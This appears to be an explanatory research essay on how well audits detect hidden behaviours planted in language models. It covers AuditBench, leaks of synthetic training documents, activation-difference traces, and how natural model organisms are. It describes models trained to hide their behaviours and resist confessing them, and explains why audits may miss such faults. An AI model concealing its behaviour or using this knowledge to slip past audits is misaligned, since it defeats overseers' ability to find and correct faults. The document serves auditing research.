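Let d be the probability that an audit finds a hidden behaviour when there is one, and f the probability that it reports one when there isn't. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a clean audit = prior odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour before the audit, and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit finds 80% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers that chance to about 17%. But if it finds 80% of planted behaviours and only 20% of natural ones, a clean result lowers the chance of a natural behaviour only to about 44%. A developer who used the detection rate for planted behaviours would greatly underestimate the remaining risk.

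A developer who thinks the natural detection rate is equally likely to be 80% or 20% should average the two chances of a miss, 20% and 80%, which gives odds of 0.5. False alarms make a clean result slightly less informative. With a detection rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the odds fall only from 1 to 0.89.

Repeating the audit may not help much. If each audit independently had a 20% chance of finding the behaviour, two clean results would lower the odds that it is present from even to 0.64. But the audit might always find one in five kinds of behaviour and never find the others. Then the first clean result would lower the odds to 0.8, and a second would leave them there.

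### Detection rates in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often audits detected hidden behaviours in 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on chat transcripts in which the assistant shows it, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 that has it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

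The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. The text-completion tool in the table has the model continue many passages of plain text, outside the usual chat format.

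| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Audit | Detection rate | Odds after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Text completion | 86.6% | 0.13 |
| Documents | Stronger | Text completion | 82.6% | 0.17 |
| Documents | Weaker | Average of all tools | 51.3% | 0.49 |
| Transcripts | Stronger | Average of all tools | 22.2% | 0.78 |

The last column assumes even prior odds and no false alarms, which makes these audits look more informative than they would be in practice. The agent knew that each model had a hidden behaviour and always made ten guesses, so it never returned a clean result. An auditor of a real model would have to decide which guesses to believe, and would probably reject some correct ones and accept some wrong ones.

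Even so, the table shows how much the detection rate depends on training. The 14 behaviours are the same in every row, yet the odds after a clean audit range from 0.13 to 0.78. Tools that worked on one group of models often failed on another. For document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

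The auditor's misses also depended heavily on the behaviour. Using chat alone, it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Repeated audits that found nothing would therefore be good evidence against the first behaviour but much weaker evidence against the second.

How well an audit works when it compares a model with its original also depends on how the behaviour was trained in. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a technique that isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights. The technique greatly improved detection on AuditBench's document-trained models but hardly helped on the transcript-trained ones.

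### Planted behaviours that leak

The document-trained models may be easier to audit partly because they sometimes repeat their training material without being asked. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined 18,584 outputs from smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. PRISM-4 or its developer, both fictional, appeared in 15.2% of them. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the model with the flattery behaviour cited PRISM-4 and its habit of offering personalised praise.

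In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Leaks that did both made up about 3% of all outputs. If they were spread evenly, an auditor who read 100 random outputs would have a 96% chance of seeing the behaviour described. Ordinary training does not usually include documents describing the faults it produces, so an auditor usually could not find those faults this way.

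The detection rates come from larger Llama models, which may leak at a different rate, as one of AuditBench's creators pointed out in reply to Arcadia Alignment. But the text-completion tool's success on document-trained Llama models suggests that they leak too. The same creator attributed another problem, broken reasoning, to a chat format without reasoning that the team had used for Qwen.

### Traces in the activations

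Narrow training can also leave traces inside a model that never appear in its answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, including some with emergent misalignment. They ran each organism and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculated

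δⱼ = average of (organism's activation − original's activation)

This difference often revealed the planted subject clearly, even though the passages were about other things, which suggests that the training had affected more than the planted subject. The researchers inserted the difference into a short prompt and looked at which tokens the model then gave the highest probability. For an organism trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included "Culinary" and "masterful". Adding the difference to the organism's activations while it answered ordinary questions made it write text much like its training data.

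The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms, and for 82% when it sent no prompts. The best agent without the activation results was allowed 50 prompts and identified the aim for only 39%. Finer details were harder to identify. The agent with activation results and five prompts earned one of the top two grades, out of five, for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the best agent without them.

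Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can predict the examples slightly better by representing cakes on every input. To test this, they replaced the component of the organism's activations along δⱼ with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

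Ordinary training covers many subjects, so it is less likely to make a model represent any one of them constantly. When the researchers applied the same technique to broad chat training, they found few traces or none. Yet the traces of narrow training were still readable when they compared the organism with a version from before chat training, although that difference included the effects of both kinds of training. A tool that relies on such traces could therefore detect 91% of planted behaviours but a much smaller share of natural faults.

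### Mixing in ordinary data

An obvious remedy is to make the training less narrow. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to the synthetic documents used to train some of their organisms. Adding just one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2, the grade for identifying only the general topic. But the organisms, particularly those based on Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from a weaker planted behaviour, which would be harder to find with any training method.

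In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to make 61 model organisms from two small models of about one billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. As a control, the researchers adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference model.

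With the quirks matched in this way, mixing in ordinary data had no consistent effect. The researchers made eight comparisons using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. The two papers differ in other ways, including their models and data, so the matching may not fully explain the disagreement. But an organism trained on mixed data is not necessarily a harder test.

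### The same quirk from different training

The training method greatly affected how hard the organisms were to read, even though the quirks were equally common. The most realistic method put the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training, instead of adding it afterwards. These organisms were nearly always among the two hardest to read with activation oracles or steering. Activation oracles identified their quirks 10.8% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the trained organisms as a whole. If these figures were audit detection rates, an audit that found nothing would lower the odds that a model had a quirk from even to 0.89 for the realistic organisms and 0.59 for the whole group.

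Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 further models to copy the answers of organisms or of models prompted to show the quirk. In the models that copied a trained organism, activation oracles identified the quirk only 16.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of the original training data made the quirk easier to identify in the first organisms, and that the copies did not pick up that style because they learned from ordinary-looking answers.

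Apart from the low scores of the realistic organisms, there was little pattern in which training methods made a quirk easy to find. The ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. Rewriting the training data for the submarine quirk also changed how easy it was to find, although the quirk and the training method stayed the same. Shuffling the training data made little difference in a test on the cake quirk, so the variation doesn't seem to be just noise. The models are tiny and the quirks harmless, and larger models with dangerous behaviours could give different results. Still, these results make it hard to treat the detection rate from any single training method as a property of the audit.

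### Measuring how natural an organism is

If detection depends on how researchers make a model organism, they need a way to tell good organisms from bad ones. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes judging organisms on three criteria.

- **Behaviour:** the organism shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely when it is absent.
- **Capability:** it keeps the original model's knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
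- **Naturalness:** its reasoning and activations contain no obvious signs of the training.

To test the reasoning, they ask another language model to distinguish the organism's answers to mathematics problems from the original's. If this judge has accuracy a, the organism's score is 2(1 − a), capped at 1, so the organism gets a perfect score when the judge does no better than chance. To test the activations, they use the technique of Minder and colleagues to reveal tokens, and the score is 1 minus the share of those tokens that relate to the planted behaviour. The capability scores are also relative to the original, so a score of 1 always means that the organism matches it.

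Training for the behaviour alone can damage everything else. Wang, Bau and Wallace therefore treat the task as making the behaviour as strong as possible while keeping the other scores above a minimum. Solving this directly would be slow and unstable, so they train an organism for the behaviour and then average its weights with the original's:

final weights = (1 − q) · original + q · trained

The trained organism has q = 1 and the original has q = 0. At some value of q in between, the behaviour may still be strong while most of the damage is gone.

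They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with three invented medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women whatever the evidence, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer the biased answer over another. The table gives the average of the capability and naturalness scores for organisms whose bias was strong enough and specific enough to the trigger.

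| Planted bias | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO averaged with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 0.921 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Asian patients | 0.952 | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Women | 0.937 | 0.980 | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement comes from DPO. Averaging the weights adds little, and for two of the three biases the gain is within the margin of error. Averaging also often weakens the bias too much. Only 18% of the averaged models met the behavioural requirements, compared with 47% of the DPO models before averaging.

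Mixing in chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the organisms picked up the style of the added data. For example, bullet points appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning after mixing with one dataset, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The mixing was also unnecessary, because the activations showed almost no traces of the training without it. The researchers therefore advise against adding chat data by default. This is consistent with the earlier result for synthetic documents, because training on those tends to leave strong traces.

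### Whether natural organisms are harder to audit

The evidence suggests that a more natural organism isn't always a harder test, so researchers can't assume that detection rates from unnatural organisms are upper limits. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues and found that the logit lens, which translates activations into likely tokens, worked better on organisms that had kept more of the original's abilities. Its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the organisms' general knowledge. Damage to an organism can apparently make its quirk harder to detect because its activations become harder to read.

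The medical organisms gave mixed results. Tools revealed more about racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but one tool revealed less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational quality. These are only correlations, and the scores measure similarity to the original model. A model with a natural fault might differ from its earlier version in many ways, so a perfect score doesn't show that an organism resembles a naturally faulty model.

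The content of the model's reasoning mattered more. Wang, Bau and Wallace had an agent audit 163 of the medical organisms. Unlike AuditBench's agent, this one did not know whether the model was biased. It did best on the race bias, which the models mentioned in 79% of their biased answers, and worst on the age bias, which they mentioned in 9%. Across the organisms, how often a model mentioned its bias correlated at 0.79 with how well the chat-only audit did. The agent used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns in those audits, so it may have missed some biases because it stopped early rather than because they were well hidden.

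### The case for known answers

The main argument for planting behaviours is that researchers know what they planted, so they can count an audit's misses and recognise false leads. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have. An auditor who didn't know which behaviours were planted could have mistaken those confessions for discoveries. However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original model's own quirks, so a guess scored as wrong could describe one of them.

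A stronger defence is that researchers can make organisms deliberately difficult. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) calls these worst-case organisms and includes AuditBench among them. Researchers hope that the hidden behaviour in these organisms is strictly harder to find than a real one, so an audit that works on them should also work on real models. A commenter objected that organisms can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to believe the organism is harder to audit, and shouldn't simply hope so.

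AuditBench doesn't yet meet that standard. Training a model not to confess makes its fault harder to find by questioning, but it doesn't remove leaked documents or traces in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerge more diffusely. A model with a planted fault can be harder to audit than a natural model with one tool and easier with another, so the detection rate for planted faults is not a lower limit on the rate for natural ones.

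*On model organisms* (2026) notes that biologists find their model organisms in the wild and expect them to resemble other species because they share ancestors and evolutionary pressures. A planted behaviour and a natural one may have very different origins, even in the same model, so the biological analogy gives little reason to expect them to be alike.

An audit can also change the model it tests. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) studied models trained to follow a hidden instruction and found that fine-tuning a model to report honestly on itself can erase the planted behaviour. The audit then looks successful even though it has removed the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

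### Known answers from ordinary models

Researchers can sometimes test an audit against known answers without planting a behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a tool that describes activations in words, using situations in which an ordinary model sometimes follows a misleading hint or makes something up. But such a test works only on models that show the behaviour often enough, which rules out the rarest and most worrying faults.

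Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried the same audit on planted and natural behaviours. They trained a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer parameters than one that doesn't. This worked for their own model organisms and for seven from AuditBench, which they chose partly because the planted behaviour was clear.

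The natural cases, both already found by other researchers, were Gemma 3 27B's expressions of distress in long conversations and Qwen3.6-35B's false claims to have run code. When only 5% of its parameters could change, Qwen's false claims reached 64% of their level with full training. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model.

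Evidence of this kind could show whether a detection rate carries over from planted to natural behaviours, but there is still very little of it. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%. The auditors also had to know which behaviour to look for. Earlier researchers had already found both natural behaviours, so a detection rate based on such cases would probably be too high for faults that nobody has found.
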